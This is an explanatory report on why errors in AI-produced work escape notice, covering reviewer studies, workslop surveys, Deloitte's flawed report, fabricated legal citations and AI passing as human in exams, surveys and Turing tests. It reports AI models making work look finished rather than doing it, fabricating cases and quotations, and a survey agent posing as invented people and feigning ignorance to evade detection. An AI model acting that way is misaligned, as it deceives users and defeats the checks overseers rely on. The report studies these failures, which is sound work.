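Even when a reviewer correctly identifies an error, the system won't necessarily act on that verdict. In one set of logic tasks, models that had correctly judged a suggested answer to be wrong still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. These problems had definite answers, so the rates may be different for a reviewer reading a long report. A system can avoid this failure by having a program block any work that the reviewer rejects.

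Greenblatt found AI reviewers helpful but not sufficient. They usually gave a reasonable picture of simple work if he told them not to trust the existing descriptions. They were less reliable when the agent that had done the work also wrote the reviewer's instructions, when its report made the work sound finished, or when nobody had told the reviewer what kind of cheating to look for. He roughly estimates that, in the worst cases, reviewers and other measures he had tailored to the problem resolved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another. He doubts that a general-purpose reviewer would have done as well.

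He also noticed that when a system used regular reviews to decide what to work on next, other reviewers became worse at judging the result. The likely reason is the same as in training. Work revised many times to satisfy one AI reviewer may contain the kinds of fault that a similar reviewer overlooks.

### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

If learning to write correct code and proofs also made models better at strategy and research, it would matter less that strategy and research are hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear standards "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define one. The difficult tasks are the ones people systematically misjudge, because training on human approval then teaches models the wrong thing.

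For such tasks, Bowkis and colleagues see two main options. Developers can train models on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or they can break a hard task into parts that people can judge. They describe progress so far as minimal. Their subject is AI safety research, where a mistake could have terrible consequences before anyone discovers it. They accept that in most fields, later work or real-world events eventually expose errors. For example, a company will find out within a year if its sales forecasts are wrong.

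The fast gains on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index show that AI is also improving at work that no simple program can grade, but they don't show why. The improvement may have carried over from coding and mathematics, or developers may have trained models directly on documents and designs, with people or other models as graders. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train a model only on tasks that a simple program can grade and test it on other tasks before and after that training.

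A LessWrong post, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, points out that tests of AI on hard-to-verify work have to rely on compromises such as imperfect AI judges, so most people probably go by their daily experience with the models. That experience is also unreliable if models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well, as Greenblatt believes. He once expected developers to train this behaviour away fairly easily, and admits he was wrong.

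Developers have a commercial reason to fix faults that customers can see. A few days after Greenblatt's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, and one commenter who tried it found it better at finishing whole tasks. For work as hard relative to the models' ability as his was, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work takes nearly as much effort as doing it. Customers rarely complain about faults they can't find, so developers have less reason to fix them.

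## Why do people miss the errors in AI work?

In an experiment published in October 2026, programmers reviewed an AI agent's code and missed 43 of 71 hidden faults, usually while confident that the code was right. Many organisations depend on such reviews. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which rely mainly on people to evaluate the results.

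### Confident reviewers, faulty code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people who knew Python six small programming tasks each. An AI agent wrote the code, and the participants decided when it was ready to hand over. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent fault, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants knew that a pass didn't prove the code correct, because they had been told that the checks covered only basic functions.

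Participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high when they missed a fault as when they found one, so a manager who asks reviewers how sure they are will learn very little. Asking how thoroughly they checked would work somewhat better, because participants rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they found the fault and 3.49 when they missed it.

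Programming skill seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers found 57% of the silent faults, and the six beginners found 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent faults found rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of that rise. If the feedback explains the rest, reviewers would get little of that help in ordinary work, because no one can tell them about faults that haven't been found.

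The tasks were short and most participants were in their twenties, so the 39% may not apply to experienced teams. But two-thirds of the tasks contained a fault, far more than most reviewers would expect from a good AI system, and people tend to find a larger share of faults when faults are common.

### Fluent writing no longer signals care

Before language models, a well-written report took time and skill, so readers could treat good writing as rough evidence that the author had been careful. Economists call this a costly signal, one that is informative because careless or incompetent people find it too hard to fake. With AI, producing a well-written report takes almost no time or skill.

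Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the change on Freelancer.com, where programmers write short applications for jobs. Before language models, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved the applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. After language models spread, it no longer did, and employers became much less willing to pay for it. But these employers saw how each job turned out, and a reader who never learns which reports were wrong has much less chance to adapt.

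In science, complex writing has been a sign of good work, but in AI-assisted papers it may now be a sign of weaker work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted ones. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The study can't establish that AI caused the reversal, and it identified AI use from abstracts with an imperfect detector. Its data end in June 2024, so they don't cover today's models.

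Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI*, tested readers directly. They showed 81 people short academic summaries, some true and some invented, such as an account of silk-making under a fictional "Hua Dynasty". Readers rated each text from 0 (completely made up) to 10 (completely factual):

| What readers saw beside the text | Average rating of invented texts | Average rating of true texts |
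|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| A label that AI had made it | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| A count of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 |

Unaided readers rated the invented texts slightly higher than the true one, though the difference could easily be due to chance. One participant judged accuracy by how the text "was worded and flowed". The result is weaker than it looks because the unaided readers saw a true text about quantum computing and invented ones about silk or matcha tea, so the topics may have affected the ratings. The researchers also made up the false content themselves and excluded experts on the topics.

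The count of verified claims helped so much partly because it was always correct. When the researchers built an automatic version, it ranked a true answer above a false one only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

### Checking can take as long as doing the work

In the programming experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairs. But participants who found the fault also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), which is consistent with careful reading. The experiment didn't measure how long they would have taken to write the code themselves.

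How checking compares with doing the work depends on the type of error. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, lists what a lawyer needs to catch different mistakes in an AI-written brief. She writes for Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records and offers some of the tools:

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | A free citation look-up |
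| A real case that doesn't support the argument | A careful reading of the case |
| A case that a later court overturned | A paid service that tracks later decisions |
| A weak argument or a needless concession | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Looking up a judgment takes seconds, but reading it may take an hour. To notice that a brief has left out the client's best argument, a lawyer has to work out what that argument is, which is much of the work of writing the brief. Omissions take a lot of work to find in other fields too. To know whether a summary of a 200-page report has missed anything important, a manager has to read the report.

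Direct measurements are scarce. In GDPval, an expert's first judgment of a task took about a quarter as long as doing the task. But the experts could compare the AI's version with a professional's, which a manager usually can't do.

Two AI systems can be almost equally accurate and still need different amounts of checking. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

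### Attention falls when most work is right

Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described checking an AI's work closely at first, then relaxing: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

The experiment suggests that alertness can fade quickly. When a silent fault came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants found it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they found it in only 1 of 11. But those 11 cases came from just six people, and overall, participants found silent faults about as often after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). A larger study would have to confirm how fast alertness fades.

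Psychologists have long known of a related problem, the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that people looking for something rare become more inclined to say it isn't there, so they miss more of the real cases. Someone screening blood samples for abnormal cells will miss a larger share of them if they appear in one sample in a hundred than if they appear in half the samples. A second reviewer used to the same run of normal samples tends to make the same mistake.

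Improvements in AI can therefore make reviewers less effective. Suppose a new model halves the true error rate from 20% to 10%, and reviewers relax so much that their detection rate falls from 50% to 9%, roughly the two rates in the programming experiment:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 20% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 9% |
| Observed error rate | 10% | 0.9% |
| Share of items with an unnoticed error | 10% | 9.1% |

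The number of errors the employer sees falls by 91%, but almost as many get past the reviewers as before. Such a steep drop in detection may be unusual, but any drop cancels part of the improvement and makes the rest look bigger than it is.

### People adopt the AI's mistakes

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may also stop looking for a different one. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and paid online participants made decisions about tutoring with the help of an AI's label. When the label was wrong, the online participants were wrong 75.5% of the time. The tutors' professional experience helped, but they were still wrong 66% of the time. People who saw no AI suggestions did better on the same questions.

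*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing its leading answers made people much more accurate on the questions it got right, but didn't meaningfully help them on the ones it got wrong. The same pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. An employer could similarly have reviewers reach their own answer before seeing the AI's, but then the review would take about as long as the work.

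People reviewing longer documents also seem inclined to accept them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants judged AI-written plans and drafts, and were generally less accurate on those with planted errors. In the extreme case, a reviewer who approved everything would be right about every clean document and wrong about every faulty one.

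### The reader assumes the sender has checked

Someone who receives a report from a colleague normally assumes the colleague has read it. If AI wrote the report, the colleague may not have, and the recipient often can't tell. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, led by the University of Melbourne. It found that 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI and 55% had presented AI-generated material as their own.

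Most people don't suspect AI unless something prompts them to. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhu and Molnar in which most recipients of a personal message didn't consider that a machine might have written it until the researchers told them. The experiment is only indirect evidence about office work. A direct test would give two groups the same faulty report, tell one group that the sender had checked it, and count the errors each group found.

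The person sending AI work may be relying on the reader. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who didn't check AI-generated content. Their main reason was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

### How often people skip the check

In the Melbourne survey, 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The question covers whether people had ever done this, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of AI work goes unchecked. Someone who once sent an unread lunch invitation counts the same as someone who never reads anything the AI writes. (A research partnership with the accounting firm KPMG Australia funds Lockey's position.)

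Some of these people had good reason not to check, because some work can tolerate errors. Several people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked important work and let trivial work through. But one admitted that they might not notice a lapse when busy. People can't report lapses they didn't notice, so surveys may understate how often important work goes unchecked.

### The cost of "workslop"

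Other surveys have asked people about the careless AI work they receive. BetterUp, a leadership coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but does little to advance the task. Nolan (2025) reports in *Is AI-generated 'workslop' to blame for a lack of productivity gains?* that 40% of 1,150 full-time US employees said they had received some in the past month. Almost half of it passed between colleagues of the same rank. Respondents said dealing with each incident took them about two hours.

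BetterUp and Stanford estimated that this costs $186 a month per affected employee, or more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. If 4,000 of those employees are affected, the yearly total is about $8.9 million. The figures all come from people's memories of how long they spent on work that had annoyed them, and the estimate leaves out any time the senders saved.

The definition is broad, and recipients had to guess whether AI had produced the work. Employees were writing bad memos and slide decks long before AI, as Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* points out. Without a count of bad human work over the same month, the survey can't show whether AI made matters worse. BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, also has a commercial interest in the finding.

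Later surveys broadly confirm that many workers think they receive such material. In *Workslop*, a representative survey of 962 US desk workers, 38% said they had received some, which took up about 3.4 hours of their time a month. Its definition was very similar to the first survey's, so it doesn't resolve the doubts about that survey.

Other survey answers vary a lot with the question asked. In the BetterUp survey, 18% of AI users admitted sending AI content that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality, while 52.7% in the later survey reported sending at least some workslop. In BetterUp's survey, 16% said they had received workslop from managers or other senior people. HR Dive reports that the figure was more than half in a survey of 1,000 workers by Zety, which sells résumé templates.

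A survey by the software company Zapier casts doubt on whether workslop wipes out the benefits of AI. Business users of AI spent an average of about 4.5 hours a week correcting its output, yet only 1% said AI made them less productive, according to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week*. This evidence is also weak, because Zapier sells AI tools and workers may misjudge their own productivity.

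All these surveys count only bad work that somebody noticed. A report with an unnoticed wrong figure doesn't appear in them, though it may do more harm than one that wasted two hours of a colleague's time.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, which it had paid A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for the work. The report examined the computer system that automatically penalises people on welfare, for example by pausing their payments. It cited academic papers that didn't exist and included a made-up quote from a Federal Court judgment.

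Neither Deloitte nor the department caught these errors before publication. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found them afterwards. According to Accounting Times, he found more than a dozen invented points attributed to his colleagues. A real professor's name beside a plausible title would have reassured an ordinary reader. AP reports that Rudge then told the media the report was "full of fabricated references".

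Deloitte began an investigation, admitted that it had used generative AI and agreed to refund part of the fee. The original was dated 4 July and the update 26 September, 12 weeks later, according to the correction note quoted in Willison (2025). The update dropped more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes and had a rewritten reference list, according to a news report carried in RealKM (2025). The department uploaded the new version on the Friday before a long weekend.

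### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 involving licensed lawyers.

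The best-known case of AI-invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the passenger's lawyers cited at least six non-existent decisions supplied by ChatGPT. When opposing counsel and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

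Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries in the database on 12 October:

| US entries | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Involving a lawyer | 587 |
| Involving a lawyer and marked as a professional sanction | 116 |

Only about one in five entries involving a lawyer led to a professional sanction. In 158 of them, a lawyer or client had to pay a median of $3,000. The largest payment was $110,204. In that case, the court called the removal of the fake citations a cover-up because the legal claims they supported had been left in. Courts have also suspended lawyers. One Colorado lawyer discovered the problem before his hearing, kept quiet, and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and served 90 days of it.

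People who have been embarrassed by an AI error don't always check the next time. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the mistake and then cited non-existent cases in the next sentence.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He has logged 117 so far in the fourth, but that figure will rise as the quarter continues and he finds older decisions. He mainly credits better AI models for the decline, and he doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. Lee (2026), a barrister, is more concerned in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. He had expected better technology to solve the problem by now, but his list of confirmed and suspected British incidents reached 100 in October.

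The errors may also be getting harder to notice. A US appeals court observed in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of the law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside, or conceded points unnecessarily. An opponent can expose an invented case with one search, but has no reason to point out a concession that helps their side. Fewer recorded errors could therefore mean that AI makes fewer of them, that more go unnoticed, or both.

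### Why the known errors are a poor sample

Courts are unusually good at exposing invented sources because the other side gains from discrediting a brief, the judge can look up each case, and the decision often becomes public. Deloitte's report was also on a public website, where a specialist could read it. Most office documents have no opponent or outside reader who might find the errors.

Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents and consultants write 100,000 AI-assisted internal reports, and 2% of each contain an invented source. If opponents and judges expose half the faulty filings, the public hears of 1,000 cases. If outsiders expose one in every thousand faulty reports, the public hears of two. The consultants would appear to be 500 times as careful as the lawyers, although they made the same number of errors.

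The known cases also overrepresent some types of error. An invented reference is easy to prove and embarrassing to explain, so it makes a good news story. An outsider would find it much harder to prove that a consultant's cost estimate rested on a bad assumption. If Deloitte's references had all been real, Rudge might have had no reason to look further, whatever the quality of the analysis.

Charlotin's count doesn't give an error rate even for the courts, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations went unchallenged. His coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain, so the large American total doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless. Lee gives a similar warning about his own list, in which 64% of the entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers. Those shares depend on how many people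 in each group use AI, how closely courts examine their filings, and how often they make mistakes. Looking up every case cited in a random sample of filings would give a better estimate.

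## Where does AI work pass as a person's work?

Exam markers at the University of Reading failed to spot 94% of the AI-written answers that researchers had slipped in among students' work, and on average they graded the AI answers higher than the students' answers. Whether work passes as a person's is separate from whether it is good, and AI work often meets only one of these standards. The fake court decisions that ChatGPT wrote for two lawyers looked like a judge's work but were worthless. A machine translation can be excellent even when everyone knows that software made it.

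### AI answers in a university exam

Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, submitted answers by OpenAI's GPT-4 to the exams of five undergraduate psychology modules, using 33 invented students. They added 63 AI submissions to 1,134 real ones. The exams, all taken at home, required either four short answers or a 1,500-word essay. The markers did not know about the experiment. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with one standard instruction and submitted its text almost unchanged, whereas a student hiding their use of AI would probably have edited it.

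About 59 of the 63 AI submissions went unnoticed. The AI work averaged half a degree class higher than real students' work, or roughly five marks, since most British degree classes are ten marks wide. It would have outscored the same number of randomly chosen students from a module 83.4% of the time. However, the real students could also have used AI at home, so we don't know how well people did without it.

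The markers judged GPT-4's answers to be good by their standard. But a university uses grades as evidence of what a student knows, and even a perfect answer from GPT-4 isn't evidence of that. A manager who needs a summary of a report, by contrast, may not care who wrote the summary.

Later studies also found that expertise does little to help markers recognise AI work. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) describes research by Deans and colleagues in which ChatGPT's graduate coursework earned at least a pass, and specialists marking work in their own field recognised it only slightly more often than chance. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), all but one of the graders said they couldn't tell the AI's answers from students', even after the researchers revealed which were which. The graders had more trouble with misleading claims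 in the AI's reasoning. Knowing that AI wrote a proof might make a grader more careful, but it wouldn't show which step was wrong.

### Invented people in online surveys

Researchers often pay people to fill in online surveys, and some participants click through without reading. Many surveys therefore include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. These checks were meant to catch careless people and simple programs.

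Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys as an invented person. Each invented person has an age, income, education level and home state, and the agent remembers its earlier answers to stay consistent. It also moves the mouse as a person would and types one letter at a time, with occasional typos. Westwood ran it on 20 attention checks, 300 times each, and it failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. At that rate, about 97% of the invented people would pass all 20 checks.

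The agent also handled questions meant to expose an AI by asking for things few people can do, such as reciting the US Constitution or writing a program in FORTRAN. It declined 97.7% of these tasks, usually by claiming not to know how. Westwood had used questions of this kind to develop the agent's instructions, so the result may not hold for new ones. The agent was less convincing on state capitals. It got 74.8% right, far more than he would expect from the public. A researcher could notice that in the whole sample, but probably not when screening respondents one at a time.

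A small number of fake respondents could reverse the result of a close election poll. If a poll of 1,600 people gives one candidate a lead of one percentage point, that candidate has 16 more supporters in the sample, and 17 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse the result. Westwood did this calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign and found that 10 to 52 fake respondents would have been enough.

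He showed what such an agent can do, but not how many are already answering surveys. A later study, which Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes, looked for them in data from 13 survey companies:

| | Responses | Probably or possibly AI-written | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve companies together | About 4,800 | Under 1% | Fewer than 48 |
| The thirteenth company | 400 | About 16% | 64 |

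The thirteenth company seems to have supplied more suspicious responses than the other twelve combined, so the share of suspicious responses depends heavily on where a researcher buys the data. Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies, funded this research and made the detection tool, and it benefits if customers trust online samples. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue that Westwood overstates the danger and mixes up different risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

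Real people use AI in surveys too. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3% of respondents from Prolific said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Researchers may therefore be analysing a chatbot's words as if they were the respondent's opinion.

### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 games of this kind with students and people recruited through Prolific. Judges chatted with the person and the machine at the same time for up to five minutes, and a typical conversation had only eight messages.

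Some models received just a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received a persona to play, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The comparison included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations, and Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, gives the results:

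| | Judges chose the AI as the human, 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona because it worked best in an earlier trial of five prompts and seven models, so the 73% is the score of a carefully prepared model. A chatbot writing in its usual manner would be much easier to recognise.

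The longer conversations may have helped the judges more than the table suggests. Everyone in the 15-minute experiment came from Prolific, and in the five-minute games, judges from Prolific had chosen LLaMa 65% of the time. LLaMa's score in the longer games was about nine points lower than that, although the drop could be due to chance. Even with 15 minutes to talk, judges didn't do better than guessing against either modern model.

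### Why judges preferred the machine

Judges who can't tell an AI from a person will pick the AI as the human about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so they had noticed a difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

In a Finnish experiment reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), 36 judges tried to tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a person. Segersven and Henttonen expected Finnish to be difficult for the model, because there is less Finnish in its training data and everyday speech differs a lot from the written language. The judges could ask whatever they liked for as long as they liked, and the games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Seventeen judges chose the human, 16 chose the AI and 3 were undecided.

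The judges also explained each of their 178 judgments along the way. Segersven and Henttonen scored each type of reason by subtracting the wrong judgments from the right ones and dividing by the total, including undecided ones. A score of 1 means the judges were always right, 0 means they did no better than chance, and a negative score means they were wrong more often than right:

| What the judge relied on | Judgments | Score |
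|---|---|---|
| What AI is known or thought to do well or badly | 24 | 0.29 |
| Memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Physical surroundings and bodily experience | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Style of language | 58 | −0.35 |

One judge pointed to a missing comma and the Finnish equivalent of "gonna". Many people take errors and colloquial words as signs of a human writer because they remember chatbots as formal and correct. But a model can write informally if someone tells it to. Judges in Jones and Bergen's games also gave style as their most common reason, mentioning typos and natural wording.

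The model no longer needed a researcher to tell it how to seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that earlier models could appear human but were not as good at working out how to do it. In Finland, the researchers gave ChatGPT the description of the experiment and let it write its own role instructions. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's, which removed length as a possible clue.

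The Finnish result is not very precise because it comes from only 36 judges. The final score was 0.03, but the true score could plausibly be as high as 0.36, which would mean that judges who made up their minds were right about two times in three.

### Stricter tests and better-informed judges

In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) found that the same model passed an easy test but failed a harder one. In the easy test, people chatted with a single partner for two minutes. In the harder one, they chatted with a person and the AI side by side for five minutes, had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and earned $1 instead of $0.50 if they chose correctly. Because the tests differed in several ways, we can't tell which difference mattered most. Jones and Bergen's judges also saw both conversations side by side but had no bonus to win, so they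 may not have tried as hard as people with money at stake.

Rahimov and colleagues also cite an experiment with no time limit in which people recognised GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. The Finnish judges had no time limit either but did no better than chance against a newer model that was playing a role, so extra time evidently doesn't help much when judges are looking for the wrong signs.

People may be better at spotting an AI imitation when they know the person being imitated. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that imitates one of its authors, built using ten years of that author's private messages. In chats with friends and colleagues, 13 of 20 judges correctly chose the real person over the system. In another 10 rounds, judges compared the system with a friend pretending to be the author, and found the system more convincing 7 times. Both results could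 easily be chance. The paper also cites a study in which such imitations fooled strangers far more often than acquaintances. AI may therefore pass as a person more easily with a company's new customers than with that person's longtime colleagues.

Few of the judges in these tests asked for anything difficult. Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A model that chats convincingly might still be unable to sort out a customer's refund, and the customer would notice when the money didn't arrive.

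### What the checks had in common

In each of these cases, someone checked the work and it met the standard they applied. They accepted it because it was plausible, complete or consistent, and they had little opportunity to find out whether it was true or where it came from:

| | What people or programs examined | What they didn't examine |
|---|---|---|
| Home exams | Whether the answer was good | Whether the student knew the subject |
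| Online surveys | Whether the respondent was attentive and consistent | Whether anyone held those opinions |
| Short chats | Whether the conversation felt natural | Whether the life it described was real |

Good results on these checks, like fluent writing, were informative only while they were hard to fake. A student who could write a good essay at home usually knew something about the subject, and a respondent who followed every instruction was almost certainly a person.

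### Can experts and software recognise AI text?

Some people do recognise AI writing. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), an expert read 36 student submissions and identified one as largely AI-written, which the student admitted. The expert may have missed others, because nobody established how the other 35 students had written theirs. General familiarity with AI doesn't seem to be enough. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made judges more accurate.

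The researchers in the same student study had first tried two popular detection programs, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT. Each program estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Their estimates for the same submission differed by 26 percentage points on average and by 80 in the worst case, so at least one program must have been badly wrong about some students.

Other detectors vary just as widely. Scarfe and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew its own detector, which had recognised only 26% of AI-written text. But *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Jabarian and Imas compared four detectors. One of them, Pangram, almost never mistook AI text for human text or the reverse, even when other software had altered the text to sound more human. The common belief that software can't recognise AI text is therefore out of date, although it is still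 true of some products in use.

A small rate of false accusations can still do a lot of harm, depending on how many people cheat. Turnitin, which sells software to universities, originally said that its detector caught 97% of ChatGPT's writing and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human texts. It later admitted that results in real use were different. But suppose that the detector did catch 97% and wrongly flagged exactly 1%, and that a university ran it on 10,000 essays:

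| | 5% of essays AI-written | 1% of essays AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 485 of 500 | 97 of 100 |
| Students' own essays flagged | 95 of 9,500 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Share of flagged essays that are the student's own | 16% | 51% |

If only one essay in a hundred came from AI, most of the accused students would be innocent. Another company, GPTZero, says universities shouldn't use its results to punish students. There is also evidence that some detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often than native speakers.

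Even a perfect detector would show only whether a person or an AI wrote the text. An employer who rejected everything it flagged would lose some good work, such as an accurate cost estimate written by an AI, and would still accept bad work by people, such as an estimate that a consultant made up.

### When everyone can write a good application

AI can do damage even when each text it writes is fine. In Galdin and Silbert's study, well-tailored applications stopped predicting which freelancers would finish the job once AI could write them.

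Suppose, for example, that half of all job applicants are reliable. 80% of the reliable applicants take the trouble to tailor their cover letters, but only 20% of the others do. Of 100 applicants, 40 reliable and 10 unreliable ones send a tailored letter, so an employer who picks someone from this group has an 80% chance of getting a reliable person. If AI makes tailoring so easy that 90% of both groups do it, the employer gets 45 tailored letters from each, and the chance falls to 50%, which is no better than picking an applicant at random.

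The letters in the second case may be better written than those in the first. A reliable freelancer who still writes a careful letter without AI gains little by it, because the employer can't tell that letter from the others. The employer has to judge reliability from something harder to fake, such as a short paid trial or the freelancer's record on earlier jobs.

Universities have also responded by changing the conditions under which students work. Scarfe and colleagues note that many have returned to in-person exams, where a supervisor can see who is writing. The study of the proof-based course recommends giving take-home exams less weight and adding in-class assessments. Supervised exams require rooms and staff. They are also harder for students with certain health conditions or responsibilities at home, which was one reason universities moved exams online.

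Survey researchers can likewise choose their respondents instead of accepting whoever signs up. Westwood thinks polls that anyone can join online are the most vulnerable, and expects polls that contact people at randomly chosen addresses or phone numbers to be largely safe. An AI agent can fill in any number of questionnaires on a website, but it can't easily get into a sample drawn at random from a list of addresses.

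## Where has AI replaced paid workers, and did its quality matter?

An employer can replace a person with AI that works less well than a good employee, because it may be enough that the AI matches the person who actually does the job or costs far less. Dan Luu, in *AI doesn't have to be very good to displace humans*, made both arguments in 2015 and repeated them in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. His main example was customer service, where researchers and auditors have since measured how well both people and AI perform.

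### Luu's argument

Luu thinks it is a mistake to compare AI with a capable, helpful employee, because many first-line customer service jobs go to people who don't care much about the work and have to use badly designed systems. He describes trying to book an MRI of his jaw at UW Health, a healthcare provider in Wisconsin. The staff first tried to book a scan of his pituitary gland. They then rejected his dentist's referral form without telling the dentist, although the form's instructions made it impossible for an outside dentist to fill it out correctly. When they did offer him appointments, the first two clashed with others in their system.

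His second argument is about price. Phone trees, the recorded menus that tell callers to press 1 for billing, are much worse than the people they replaced, but they are so much cheaper that most companies use them anyway.

Luu's claim is more modest than his title suggests. In 2015, he argued only that computers could already match apathetic people in a badly designed system. He wasn't sure they would match helpful people in a well-designed one within his lifetime. He thought an ordinary booking website would have served him better than UW Health's staff or a simple chatbot. He also describes how Google had automated so much of its customer support that someone who needed help with AdSense, its advertising service, spent months running a Facebook ad to look for a Google employee.

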